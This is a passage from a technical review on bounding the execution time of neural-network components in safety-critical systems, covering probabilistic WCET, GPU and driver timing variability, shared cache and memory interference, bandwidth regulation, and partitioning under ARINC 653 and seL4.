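*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) compares this method with a simple margin for a neural system that estimates people's posture from radar. The margin method takes the time that 99.9% of runs stay within and adds 5%. Curves fitted to 10,000 frames per operating profile put the budget for a 10⁻⁶ chance of overrun 0.4 to 1.3 ms higher, so if the curves are right, the 5% margin is too small for that target. The paper describes its timing guarantee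 as an empirical property of the tested data, not a proof.

The average number of overruns does not depend on whether they are independent, but the chance of two in a row does. Suppose a brake controller can tolerate one late result but not two in a row. If overruns were independent, the budget of 70 would give a double overrun with probability 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ an hour. But overruns at a crowded junction tend to cluster, so a second may be almost certain after the first. The hourly figure could then be close to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, a billion times higher.

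Bozhko, Marković and colleagues (2023), in *What Really is pWCET?*, gave the first fully formal definition of probabilistic worst-case execution time (pWCET). They proved that an analysis using this definition can safely treat runs as independent even when the real execution times are not. However, the pWCET curve must hold in the worst circumstances, such as a crowded junction, and not just on average over a journey. Mixing measurements from empty and crowded roads does not meet this condition.

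### Whether software can have a failure rate

Esper and colleagues doubt that certification authorities will accept such probabilities. Targets like 10⁻⁹ failures an hour apply to whole functions, and the researchers found no paper that justifies applying them to the software alone. Authorities judge software by how rigorously engineers developed and checked it, and don't assign it a failure rate. Esper and colleagues also quote DO-178C's statement that available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

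The quotation is weaker support than it looks, because that passage is about predictions from data such as the rate at which developers find defects, which is a different kind of evidence from measured execution times. The other points are stronger. If a certain input makes a program run too long, the cause is a design error, and the overrun will recur every time that input arrives.

*Fitting Software Execution-Time Exceedance into a Residual Random Fault in ISO-26262* (2018) proposes treating execution-time overruns in car software much like random hardware faults. The method randomizes hardware timing, so that unlucky combinations of low-level events occur by chance instead of depending on details the engineer cannot control. Engineers then derive an overrun rate from measurements and compare it with ISO 26262's targets in the safety case.

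This makes the comparison with hardware faults more reasonable, since part of the variation is now random. But it requires suitable hardware. It also cannot randomise the traffic, so engineers need a separate argument for the inputs.

### Why a fixed network looks predictable

In the central part of many networks, the amount of computation does not depend on the input. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, each output connected to every input, needs 500,000 multiplications whether the image shows an empty road or a crowd. The program has no loops whose length depends on the image and no branches that skip work. *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems* (Agrawal, Baruah and Burns, 2020) uses this to justify a simplifying assumption that a network's actual run time stays close to its worst-case execution time (WCET). The paper describes networks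 with a known number of layers as having "very predictable and deterministic running times".

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that inference on a GPU with no other load took 10.6 ms on average and no more than 10.9 ms in 99% of runs.

However, the same arithmetic does not always take the same time. Swami and Chougule ran the image-classification network MobileNetV2 on both the GPU and the CPU of their Jetson, in five series of 100 runs on each, with no added load.

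| | Mean | 99th percentile (average of five series) | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 1.228 ms | 1.276 ms | 3.924 ms |
| Ordinary processor | 171.0 ms | 219.5 ms | 249.6 ms |

On the GPU, the 99th percentile was 4% above the mean, but the longest run took more than three times the mean. At least one run would have exceeded a budget of about 1.9 ms, which is 50% above the 99th percentile. On the ordinary processor, run times clustered around 80 ms, 120–160 ms and 190–220 ms with the same model and input, and Swami and Chougule do not know why.

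A neural network's first run is often slower than later ones. In early tests on the GPU, the first run took about 3.21 ms, compared with 1.22 ms for the runs that followed, so each measured series was preceded by ten unmeasured runs. Excluding these runs is sensible when measuring normal operation, but if a system stops a network's program after an overrun and later restarts it, the first result may again be late, and the time budget has to allow for that.

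### Work that depends on the input

The network is usually only part of the neural component. An object detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object, and post-processing compares them to remove duplicates. If it compares every pair, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500. A developer can bound the execution time by limiting the number of boxes, but then has to show that the program won't discard a pedestrian when it reaches the limit.

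Some networks have early exits, extra outputs partway through that let the program skip the remaining layers when confidence is already high. The longest path is easy to identify, since it includes every layer and every confidence check. But if most test images are easy, few runs will follow that path, and a curve fitted to the measured times may underestimate how often difficult images occur.

Language models vary much more in execution time because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and run the network again for each token. Suppose a cabin assistant needs up to 200 ms to read a question and up to 40 ms to generate each token. A 10-token answer takes up to 0.6 seconds and a 200-token answer up to 8.2 seconds. Limiting answers to 50 tokens bounds the time at 2.2 seconds, though it may cut some answers off. The time per token also tends to grow with the length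 of the text, so the engineer has to measure it at the maximum length allowed.

For models that control robots, the amount of work can also depend on how many possible actions the program considers. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports times for π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. One inference takes 310.4 ms on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and 127.2 ms on the newer Jetson Thor. With a batch of 20, these times rise to 676.6 ms and 267.0 ms. The developer chooses the batch size, so this variation doesn't rule out a bound, but any estimate applies only to the batch size tested.

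### Drivers and clock speeds

The CPU has to start each inference on the GPU and detect when it finishes. Scheduling research usually models this as a chain of segments that alternate between the CPU and the accelerator, each with its own WCET, as Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture*. The WCETs are inputs to these models. Even measuring a GPU segment requires care, because the CPU queues the work and can continue immediately, so a timer that stops when the driver accepts the work does not measure the inference.

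*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) shows how much time the driver can add to inference. The NVIDIA team states that calls to CUDA, the company's own GPU software, have no timing guarantees. They timed five image-classification networks on a workstation, running each 50,000 times after 5,000 warm-up runs, and gave the program that started the inferences its own processor core.

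When the rest of the machine was idle, the slowest runs did not take much longer than typical ones. When other programs kept the remaining cores, memory and storage busy, the gap between the fastest and slowest run grew to between 1.05 and 2.15 ms for four of the networks. For the fifth, EfficientNet-B0, it reached 97.99 ms, although half of its runs finished within 0.832 ms. Repeat tests also produced long delays. Inference times on IGX Thor, an embedded computer, also had a long tail under load.

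To fix this, the team starts a program on the GPU once and leaves it running. The GPU then checks for new images, runs the network and writes the result without waiting for the ordinary processor. Under the same load on the workstation, the gap between the fastest and slowest run fell to 0.009–0.086 ms. In a camera system on an IGX Orin embedded computer with a separate graphics card, the longest software processing time fell from 2.60 to 0.31 ms. That system only corrected and displayed images, so the result is evidence about the driver, not about inference.

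This removes a large source of variation but does not produce a WCET bound. Sinha and colleagues note that the GPU's caches and memory still affect timing. Their tests may also have been too short for the chip to reach its highest temperature, since 50,000 runs at 0.832 ms each take about 42 seconds if run back to back.

Many chips lower their clock speed when they get too hot or use too much power. If a GPU slows from 1 GHz to 600 MHz, a 10 ms inference that is limited by computation takes 16.7 ms. Every run stays slow until the chip cools, so many slow runs can occur in a row. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) tracked temperature, power and clock speed while four inference programs ran on a Jetson Orin AGX, and the GPU's clock speed remained stable. An engineer would need the same result at the highest temperature the car can reach. It is safer to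 fix the clock at a speed the chip can sustain at that temperature and measure the network's execution time at that speed.

### Using an estimate without a proven bound

*DARIS* (2025), a scheduler for several networks on one GPU, predicts each network's run time from its longest recent runs. This suits soft deadlines, which a system may occasionally miss. A mixed-criticality scheduler could also use the prediction as C(LO), the smaller of its two run-time estimates, but not as C(HI), the larger, because the next run may take longer than any recent one.

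Esper and colleagues argue that handling an overrun safely matters more than estimating the WCET accurately. In a car, the braking function could check the age of the latest object list and begin slowing the car when the list is too old. The engineer must prove that the check always runs on time and that the car can travel safely until the list reaches its age limit. The check is a few lines of ordinary code, so static analysis can bound its execution time if the processor's latencies are available. The network's measured run times would then determine how often the car slows down unnecessarily.

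## Interference through caches, memory and input/output

Engineers usually measure or calculate a program's execution time as if nothing else on the chip were accessing memory. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) notes that a worst-case execution time (WCET) on a multicore chip is correct only if it accounts for the cache misses that other cores cause.

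On a busy chip, a memory request can wait in several places. A core first checks its private cache, then a larger cache that it shares with other cores. If neither has the data, the request crosses the interconnect that links the parts of the chip and reaches a memory controller, which fetches a 64-byte line from main memory. Accelerators and other devices use the same interconnect, usually through an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates and checks their addresses.

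### Shared cache space

A network's weights are usually much larger than the shared cache. When a core reads through them, they push a control loop's data out of the cache, and the loop has to fetch it again from main memory. An accelerator has the same effect if its traffic passes through a cache it shares with the cores. Yun and Valsan, in *Evaluating the Isolation Effect of Cache Partitioning on COTS Multicore Platforms*, recorded slowdowns of up to 103 times when programs on different cores shared a cache without any control. They designed their test programs to provoke the worst case, so an ordinary network would probably do less harm.

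Cache partitioning prevents these evictions. A cache works like a table in which an item's physical address determines its row (a "set"), and the item can occupy any column (a "way") in that row. Way partitioning reserves columns for a core and needs hardware support. Page colouring reserves rows and needs only an operating system or hypervisor that chooses the physical addresses of each program's pages.

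Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, tested way partitioning on three chips and compared it with page colouring on two of them. The DynamIQ Shared Unit links a cluster of Arm cores and can divide their shared cache into four groups of ways. On the Rockchip RK3568, a program that tracks objects in video took up to 1.28 times as long when another core read memory heavily. Giving each core half of the cache reduced this to at most 1.08 times. Neither way partitioning nor page colouring was consistently better.

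Both methods leave each program with less cache, which increases the load on main memory. Way partitioning can also slow programs that use many addresses from the same row, because fewer columns can hold them. Page colouring ties a program's share of main memory to its share of the cache, so a network with a quarter of the colours can use only a quarter of the memory, which is awkward for a large model. Colours are also scarce. The Xilinx ZCU104 board tested in *SP-IMPact* (2025) has 16, but the Bao hypervisor uses only 8 because using all 16 would also split each core's private cache.

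Cache partitioning barely helped when the neighbouring program wrote long runs of data. Some Arm cores detect such runs and send them to memory, bypassing the shared cache. On the RK3568, a program that finds stable regions in images slowed down by up to 6.2 times without partitioning and 6.1 times with three quarters of the cache to itself. After Pradhan and colleagues switched the bypass off, these slowdowns fell to 2.2 and 1.72 times. Neural software that runs on a CPU core and writes out large layer results could trigger the bypass, so an engineer who relies on partitioning should check this setting.

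NVIDIA's Orin chip has a further cache level that all its clusters share and that the unit cannot partition. On this chip, a program given a quarter or half of its cluster's cache ran slower under interference than it did with the cache undivided. The slowdown was minimal when the interfering program ran in a different cluster. This approach takes no cache space from the safety task, but requires a cluster with no other demanding programs.

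### Full registers and buffers inside the cache

Partitioning divides the cache's storage, but the cores still share its control hardware. When a cache does not have a requested line, it records the miss in a miss-status holding register (MSHR) until the data arrives, so it can serve other requests in the meantime. If every register is in use, though, the cache accepts no requests, even for data it already holds.

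Valsan, Yun and Farshchi, in *Addressing Isolation Challenges of Non-blocking Caches for Multicore Real-Time Systems*, showed how severe cache interference can be on the Arm Cortex-A15. Each core can wait for about 6 misses at once, while the shared cache can track 11, so two busy cores can use up that capacity. They gave a test program its own core and cache partition, which held all of its data. When three other cores wrote continuously to main memory, the program took 21.3 times as long.

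Real programs slowed down less. A stereo-vision program that calculates distances took 6.4 times as long on NVIDIA's Tegra TK1, which also has Cortex-A15 cores. There was almost no slowdown on the simpler Cortex-A7, because each of its cores handles only one cache miss at a time. On an Intel Xeon with a second private cache for each core, the same set of real programs slowed by at most 30%. Pradhan and colleagues also saw no interference when a program's data fitted in its private caches. A short safety check that stays within a private cache is therefore well protected from a neural network on another core, as long as nothing else on its own core evicts its data.

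A cache also blocks when its buffer of modified lines waiting to be written back to memory is full, so a low number of outstanding misses does not fully protect a chip. Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, used this to slow a program on a Raspberry Pi 3 by a factor of 346, although the board's Cortex-A53 cores are fairly simple. Partitioning the cache cut the program's miss rate from 20.25% to 0.32% but left the slowdown almost unchanged.

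These figures come from programs designed to attack the cache, and a neural network would rarely write data so continuously. But if the safety argument has to hold whatever the neural software does, it must cover a fault that makes the software behave like one of these programs.

Valsan and colleagues propose hardware that lets the operating system limit how many misses each core can have outstanding. They also tried adding registers in a simulated four-core chip. With 8 registers in the shared cache, the worst slowdown was 14.4 times, but with 24, the test programs that full registers had slowed ran almost as fast as they did alone. More registers make the cache larger and harder to build, while limits on each core slow memory-heavy programs. In simulation, several such programs ran more than 50% faster with six registers per core than with one. The limits would probably slow neural inference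 on a core too, but they would hardly slow many control programs, which gain little from having several misses outstanding at once.

Large shared caches are divided into banks, and requests for the same bank have to queue. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) proposes limiting a program's traffic separately for each bank instead of for the whole cache, so that the limit applies only where requests collide.

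### Memory banks and row buffers

Main memory also consists of banks, each a grid of rows and columns. To read a line, the memory controller first copies its whole row into the bank's row buffer. Further requests for that row are fast, but a request for a different row has to wait while the bank writes the old row back and opens the new one. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum time between opening one row and opening another in the same bank as 45 to 65 nanoseconds (ns). This time has hardly changed over several generations of memory because it depends on the electrical properties of the memory cells.

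A neural workload can delay a safety task by opening other rows in the memory banks that hold the task's data. Many memory controllers increase throughput by serving requests for an open row before older requests for a closed one, regardless of which task is more critical. This reordering can lengthen the delay. *Parallelism-Aware Memory Interference Delay Analysis for COTS Multicore Systems* (2014) identifies the large number of earlier requests that such a controller can put ahead of a new one as the biggest factor in the worst-case delay.

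In the worst case, every request goes to a different row of the same bank, so each one has to open a new row. If each opening takes 60 ns and delivers 64 bytes, the memory supplies about 1.07 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Sullivan and colleagues call this the guaranteed bandwidth and measured it on four computers.

| Computer | Banks | Peak bandwidth | Measured guaranteed bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
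| Raspberry Pi 4 | 8 | 12.8 GB/s | 0.94 GB/s |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 16 | 17.1 GB/s | 0.95 GB/s |
| Intel i7-8700 desktop | 128 | 34.1 GB/s | 1.32 GB/s |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin AGX | 256 | 204.8 GB/s | 1.04 GB/s |

On the Orin, the guaranteed memory bandwidth is about half a percent of the peak. A neural network that processes camera images and needs 3 GB/s would easily get it on average, but nobody could guarantee that bandwidth without knowing which memory banks the other programs use.

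Bank-aware allocation deals with this by choosing physical addresses, as page colouring does, so that each core's programs have their own banks. A network confined to a few banks loses much of the parallelism that makes its memory fast. The cores also still share the controller's queues and the wires to the memory chips. The method depends on knowing how the controller assigns addresses to banks, which manufacturers often do not publish. On the two Raspberry Pis, a few address bits select the bank directly. The pattern that Sullivan and colleagues recovered for the Orin combines many bits, some of which vary within a single 4-kilobyte page. An operating system that allocates memory in 4-kilobyte pages can therefore assign groups of banks on the Orin, but not individual banks.

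### The interconnect and accelerator traffic

Programs can delay each other even if they never access main memory. Valsan and colleagues ran four programs whose data all fitted in the shared cache of a Cortex-A15, and the measured program took up to 2.6 times as long as it did alone. They attribute this to contention for the link between the cores and the cache. The slowdown is much smaller than when the cache's miss-status holding registers are full, because a cache responds faster than main memory and the link becomes free sooner.

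Accelerators increase the load on the interconnect and the memory behind it. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) treats them as independent sources of traffic in an interference analysis intended for certification. A GPU that serves one application at a time can count as a single source in that analysis, but only if the platform prevents a second application from using it.

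*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of how neural traffic affects ordinary control software. Zhang and Ma ran four routine robot tasks on the processor cores of a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose cores and GPU share one memory: mapping nearby obstacles, finding neighbouring points in a scan, calculating distances from two cameras, and searching the robot's stored memories. These tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when the GPU was generating text with a language model. The same test showed no slowdown on an H200 server, where the GPU has its own memory.

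An 8-billion-parameter language model reads 15.2 gigabytes for every token it generates, while each of the robot tasks moves at most 1.6 gigabytes per run. Zhang and Ma suspect that the chip divides bandwidth according to how many requests each has waiting, and a GPU can have thousands. Limiting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units helped the robot tasks very little.

A designer could instead regulate traffic where it enters the interconnect. Benz developed AXI-REALM, an interconnect add-on that does this, and reports that it restored the performance of time-critical programs on an automotive-grade chip while accelerators moved data. Only a chip's manufacturer can add such hardware.

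Another approach is to divide access to the interconnect by time. Burns and Davis describe designs that give each core fixed slots on the bus, and others that admit memory requests from only one criticality level at a time. Fixed slots make the longest wait easy to calculate, but a slot is wasted when its core has nothing to send. Admitting one criticality level at a time prevents a LO network's requests from interfering with a HI task's, so the engineer only has to analyse the delays among the HI tasks.

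### Address translation for devices

The IOMMU stops an accelerator from overwriting another partition's data, but devices also share the IOMMU itself. It keeps recent address translations in small caches, and when a translation is missing, it looks the address up in tables in main memory.

*Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (Costa, Martins and Pinto, 2025) measured this effect on a Xilinx ZCU104, which has four Cortex-A53 cores and an Arm IOMMU. The IOMMU has several small translation caches, each serving a group of devices, and a larger central one behind them. The manufacturer does not document their sizes, so Costa and colleagues made a device access more and more pages and counted new entries. They found that the small cache holds 64 translations. They could not measure the central cache and assumed it holds 2,000 entries, based on Arm's documentation.

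The device under test was a data-transfer engine in the board's programmable logic. It made 16-byte transfers from 63 pages in turn. Those pages and the destination page exactly filled the small cache. A program on the four cores then drove eight channels of a second transfer engine that used the same cache. One version of the program touched enough pages to fill the small cache, and the other touched enough to fill the central one. The transfers were tiny so that they would put little load on the memory. As a control, Costa and colleagues repeated the test with translation switched off.

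| Time per transfer, engine at 100 MHz | Alone | With the small cache under pressure | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, translation off | 185.7 ns | 194.8 ns | 1.05 times |
| Average, translation on | 184.8 ns | 272.3 ns | 1.47 times |
| Longest, translation on | 210 ns | 300 ns | 1.43 times |

Address translation added no measurable delay while the engine ran alone, because every address was already in the cache. In the control experiment, the bus and memory accounted for only a small part of the slowdown. Even the fastest transfers took at least 1.39 times as long under interference. Filling the central cache gave almost the same averages as filling the small one. With the engine's clock at 300 MHz, the slowdown averaged 1.51 times and reached 1.79 times in the worst case.

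The delay matters mainly for small transfers. Costa and colleagues found that it stayed at about 100 ns regardless of transfer size. Throughput fell by about 32% for 16-byte transfers, 10% for 1 kilobyte and 2% for 4 kilobytes. The 100 ns figure seems to apply only to the 100 MHz setup, because a 1.51-fold slowdown at 300 MHz adds only about 31 ns to a transfer that takes 61 ns alone.

The experiment did not include a program on a processor core, whose memory accesses do not pass through the IOMMU. The effect would delay a safety task when it waits for a device, for example for sensor readings that arrive in many small transfers. If a control loop waited for 1,000 such transfers one after another, an extra 100 ns each would delay it by 0.1 ms. Cache and memory effects can cause far longer delays, but 0.1 ms could matter to a loop that runs 1,000 times a second.

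A neural accelerator could easily cause this interference. With 4-kilobyte pages, 100 megabytes of weights need more than 24,000 translations, far more than either cache holds. With 2-megabyte pages they need only 48, but Costa and colleagues note that pages this large rule out page colouring, so the engineer has to choose which channel to control. They suggest, but did not test, limiting the traffic of individual devices, which newer IOMMUs support, or using colouring to divide the translation cache.

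### Bandwidth budgets

A bandwidth budget limits how much memory traffic a program can create in each period. The best-known implementation is MemGuard, a Linux kernel module. According to Bechtel and Yun, it uses a hardware counter to track each core's memory traffic. If a core reaches its limit within a period, typically 1 ms, MemGuard stops it until the next period begins.

A core that has used up its memory budget stays stopped even when the memory is idle, so tight budgets waste capacity. Bechtel and Yun reduced this waste by giving each core separate budgets for reading and writing. A low write limit keeps the cache's write buffer from filling up, while a high read limit lets ordinary programs, which depend more on reads, run at nearly full speed.

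A limit on total traffic still does not prevent attacks on a single bank. Sullivan and colleagues built a program that slowed other cores severely with very little traffic by sending all of it to one bank. To prevent this with a total limit, the budgets of all other programs together would have to stay within about 1 GB/s on most of the computers they listed. They designed hardware that keeps a separate budget for each bank, so a program can use much more bandwidth in total if it spreads its requests. In simulations of an open-source RISC-V chip, less critical programs achieved 5.74 times the throughput on average, with the same protection for the real-time tasks. Existing chips would need new hardware to keep per-bank budgets.

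MemGuard also counts only the memory traffic of processor cores. It misses the traffic of an accelerator that fetches its own weights, and stopping the core that started the inference does not stop the fetching. On the DGX Spark, Zhang and Ma found no usable counters for memory traffic and no interface for limiting it.

Their scheduler, Ripple, needs no counters because the amount of data each layer reads is known in advance from the network's structure. Ripple releases a few layers at a time and counts their traffic against every running robot task. It learns from each task's past runs how much a gigabyte of GPU traffic delays the task. Suppose a task takes 40 ms alone, has a deadline of 60 ms, and is delayed 5 ms by each gigabyte. It can then tolerate (60 − 40) / 5 = 4 gigabytes of traffic per run. The language model reads 15.2 gigabytes per token, so it would have to spread one token over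 at least four such runs.

Small steps were essential. With the pause command of ordinary inference software, the GPU finished its current pass through the network before stopping, and the worst-affected robot task missed 84.8% of its deadlines. Ripple kept every task's missed deadlines below the 2% target in all tested settings and still generated text at 90.4% of the speed achieved with the pause command. It needs modified inference software and exclusive use of one of the chip's fast cores.

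A miss rate of 2% is acceptable for some robot tasks but not for many safety functions. At that rate, a task that runs ten times a second could miss 720 deadlines an hour. Ripple also uses earlier runs to predict delays, so it does not give a WCET bound. Its result is stronger evidence that software can control accelerator traffic than that a safety case could rely on that control.

### Separate load and compute phases

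The predictable execution model (PREM), from 2011, keeps most of a task's run free of memory traffic. The programmer divides the task into load phases, which copy everything it will need into its cache or local memory, and compute phases, which work only on that data. A scheduler lets only one task load at a time, so loads never collide.

SiGAMMA, from 2017, extends the idea to GPUs. While a processor core is in a load phase, SiGAMMA stops the GPU from accessing memory by occupying it with a high-priority program that does no useful work. Zhang and Ma tried this method on the DGX Spark, blocking the GPU whenever a robot task was running. It met their 2% target only with the two or three loosest deadlines, and it wasted GPU time. They used SiGAMMA's published settings without tuning them, so tuning might improve the results.

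PREM makes the delay much easier to analyse, but it requires restructuring the code and fitting each phase's data in the cache. A small control loop can meet both conditions. A language model's weights do not fit in a cache, so the model would have to stop and load again for every part of a layer. The compute phase also needs its data to stay in the cache, which requires partitioning if other programs share that cache. If several other cores or accelerators can still cause misses during the compute phase, the registers that track outstanding misses can fill up and block even the compute phase's cache hits.

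### Arm MPAM

Arm's specification for Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM) would put several of these controls into hardware. Each memory request carries a partition number, and the caches and memory controllers along its path can apply that partition's limits on cache space or bandwidth. Because the number travels with the request, MPAM could limit accelerators as well as cores.

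There is little evidence yet of how well MPAM protects deadlines. Pradhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a lack of processors with MPAM prevented practical tests, and *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) also found no commercial platform that offered it. In November 2026, Zhang and Ma reported that the DGX Spark's firmware does not enable it. Intel's comparable technology has been on sale for years, but researchers have found that it does not always isolate real-time programs effectively. An engineer should therefore not assume that MPAM works as specified on a particular chip. A limit on total bandwidth would also not prevent conflicts within a single memory bank.

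### Calculating the delay

To use any of these controls in a safety argument, an engineer has to calculate its effect in milliseconds. Suppose a control task takes at most 4 ms when the rest of the chip is idle, and makes at most 20,000 requests to main memory. One other core is active. Each of its requests can delay at most one of the task's requests, by up to 100 ns, and each of the task's requests can be delayed only once. The delays add to the execution time.

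| Traffic from the other core | Added delay | Bound on execution time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 ms |
| No limit | 20,000 × 100 ns = 2 ms | 6 ms |
| At most 5,000 requests while the task runs | 5,000 × 100 ns = 0.5 ms | 4.5 ms |

In general, the bound is the task's execution time when it runs alone, plus the delay per request times the number of requests made by the task or by its neighbour, whichever is smaller.

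Converting a budget per millisecond into a limit for the whole run takes repeated calculation, because the delay from the requests can make the run overlap more periods. Suppose the other core may send 1,000 requests in each 1 ms period. A 4 ms run can overlap five periods, because it may begin and end partway through one. That allows 5,000 requests and gives a bound of 4.5 ms. But a 4.5 ms run can overlap six periods, which allows 6,000 requests and raises the bound to 4.6 ms. A 4.6 ms run still overlaps at most six periods, so 4.6 ms is the final bound. Keeping the bound to 4.5 ms would require a budget of at most 833 requests per period.

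These budgets are very small for a neural network. At 64 bytes each, 1,000 requests per millisecond amount to 64 MB/s, so a network that needs 3 GB/s would run at about a fiftieth of its intended speed. Under the same assumptions, any neighbour that sends 20,000 requests in 6 ms, or about 213 MB/s, can cause the full delay of 2 ms. Counting requests therefore helps little if the neighbour is a network that has to keep up with a camera.

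It is often better to reduce the number of requests the safety task makes. If a larger cache partition cut them from 20,000 to 4,000, the bound would be at most 4.4 ms no matter how much traffic the network created.

This result still depends on the limit of 100 ns per request, the weakest assumption in the example. If an accelerator can place five requests for other rows of the same bank ahead of each of the task's requests, and each takes 60 ns, the delay per request is 300 ns. For 20,000 requests, the bound rises to 4 + 6 = 10 ms. Separate banks or a limit on the number of waiting requests would limit the delay, but the engineer has to show that the control works on the actual chip.

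### What happens to C(LO) and C(HI)

C(LO) and C(HI), the smaller and larger estimates of a task's execution time, depend partly on what else runs on the chip, although mixed-criticality schedulers treat them as properties of the task. In the example, the same code on the same core has a bound of 4, 4.5, 6 or 10 ms, depending on that other work and how the chip limits it.

Suppose engineers timed the control task on an otherwise idle chip and set C(LO) to 5 ms, 25% above the measured time, and C(HI) to 7 ms. A network on another core can stretch a run to 6 ms. The task then exceeds C(LO), and AMC switches to HI mode and drops the LO tasks on the control task's core, although they didn't cause the delay. Dropping them frees processor time, but the network keeps sending requests, so the next run may be just as slow and the LO tasks may lose much of their service. With the limit of 5,000 requests,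 the run takes at most 4.5 ms and the scheduler never switches.

If the delay per request is 300 ns, the run can take 10 ms, which exceeds C(HI), and AMC then guarantees nothing. The schedulability test would not detect this, because its equations include only the time that other tasks spend on the same core. C(HI) therefore has to include the largest delay that other cores and devices can cause. C(LO) can leave some of that delay out, but the system will then switch modes more often.

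Researchers have adapted the mode switch to memory traffic. Burns and Davis describe a design in which each core runs tasks of only one criticality, and the system slows or stops the LO cores if their measured interference with the HI cores exceeds a bound calculated in advance. They also describe a memory controller that can give HI tasks more bandwidth after a mode switch. Both methods act on the source of the delay, unlike dropping tasks on the control task's own core. To protect a task from a neural accelerator in the same way, the system would have to measure the accelerator's traffic and interrupt it within a few milliseconds. Neither was possible with the DGX Spark's own tools, and one pass through the language model on that machine took about 70 ms.

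## Partitions enforced by operating systems and hypervisors

Operating systems and hypervisors rely on two pieces of hardware to enforce partitions. The memory management unit looks up every address a program uses in a table that only the operating system can change, and blocks any access outside the program's own memory. A timer returns control of the processor to the operating system after a set time, so a program in an endless loop cannot keep the core. Systems differ mostly in how they divide processor time. Some follow a fixed timetable, some give each program a time budget, and some give each partition its own cores.

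### Fixed windows in ARINC 653

ARINC 653, the avionics specification, defines two levels of scheduling. At the upper level, the engineer writes a timetable that gives each partition one or more time windows. The timetable covers a fixed span, called the major frame, and repeats while the system runs. At the lower level, each partition runs its own tasks by priority during its windows.

Suppose one core has a 20 ms major frame and three partitions. The control partition contains a speed check, which needs 1 ms every 10 ms, and a lower-priority control loop, which needs up to 8 ms every 20 ms.

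| Window | Partition | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 ms | Control | Speed check until 1 ms, then the first 4 ms of the control loop |
| 5–6 ms | Network | Network driver |
| 6–10 ms | Perception | Neural post-processing |
| 10–15 ms | Control | Speed check until 11 ms, then the last 4 ms of the control loop |
| 15–16 ms | Network | Network driver |
| 16–20 ms | Perception | Neural post-processing |

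The control loop finishes by 15 ms, and the engineer can calculate this without knowing how much time the programs in the other partitions need. Those programs can still slow the loop through the cache. By 10 ms, the post-processing may have replaced all of the loop's data in the core's private cache. If that cache holds 512 lines and each takes 100 nanoseconds to fetch again, refilling it takes about 0.05 ms. The loop's 8 ms has to include this time.

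Fixed windows waste time when a task finishes early. If the control loop needs only 5 ms, it finishes at 12 ms and the core stays idle until 15 ms, even if post-processing work is waiting. Urgent work can also wait a long time. A packet that arrives just after 6 ms waits 9 ms for the next network window, and a 1-gigabit-per-second link could deliver about 1.1 megabytes in that time. Shorter, more frequent windows would reduce the wait, but every extra switch takes time and may require another cache refill.

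Partitions exchange messages through ports that the engineer defines in advance. A sampling port keeps only the latest message and flags it as invalid once it is older than a set limit. The flag would expose an obstacle list left over from an earlier image, if the receiving partition checks it.

### Time budgets in seL4

In Heiser's example of the network driver and the control loop, fixed windows or a ranking by criticality would make the driver wait too long, and priority alone would let a flood of packets starve the loop of processor time. The mixed-criticality (MCS) version of the seL4 kernel therefore uses priority to run the most urgent program first and a separate budget to limit how much processor time it gets.

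The kernel stores the budget C in an object called a scheduling context, along with a period T that is at least as long as C. To use a scheduling context, a program must hold a capability for it, which is an unforgeable access right that the kernel checks. A program without a scheduling context cannot run, however high its priority.

The period matters as well as the share. With the higher priority and a budget of 0.2 ms per 1 ms, the driver gets at most a fifth of the core. A budget of 2 ms per 10 ms would give it the same share, but the driver could delay the loop for 2 ms at a time and might have to wait 8 ms after using up its budget.

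Programs of different criticality often need the same data. In a fuller version of Heiser's example, the control loop reads a list of waypoints that a less critical communication program updates. Both call a small server program that holds the list. The server has no scheduling context of its own, so it runs on the context of the client that called it, and the kernel counts the time against that client's budget. A client that floods the server with requests uses up its own budget instead of the control loop's. The server also runs at a high enough priority that no other client can interrupt it halfway through an operation.

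If the communication program's budget runs out during an update, the list stays half-written until the program that handles timeouts lends the server time or undoes the update. The handler can also lower the client's priority. Heiser mentions a pending proposal for budget thresholds, which could prevent the problem by refusing a call unless the client has enough time left to complete it.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

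The central seL4 proof, functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code always behaves as specified. In May 2026, Heiser expected the MCS version to have this proof in mid-2027. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, completed it for RISC-V processors in June 2026, about a year early. In August it also completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm, which show that the kernel stops programs from changing or learning data without permission. Those proofs apply to the kernel without time budgets.

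| What a safety case might need | Latest reported status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness with time budgets, 64-bit RISC-V | Proved |
| Functional correctness with time budgets, 64-bit Arm | In progress |
| Proofs for several cores | In progress, due in the third quarter of 2028 |
| Longest time a kernel operation can take | The analysis covers the whole kernel, but with placeholder values |
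| A formal method for showing that critical programs meet their deadlines | Due in September 2027 |
| Start-up code and address translation for devices | Outside the proofs |

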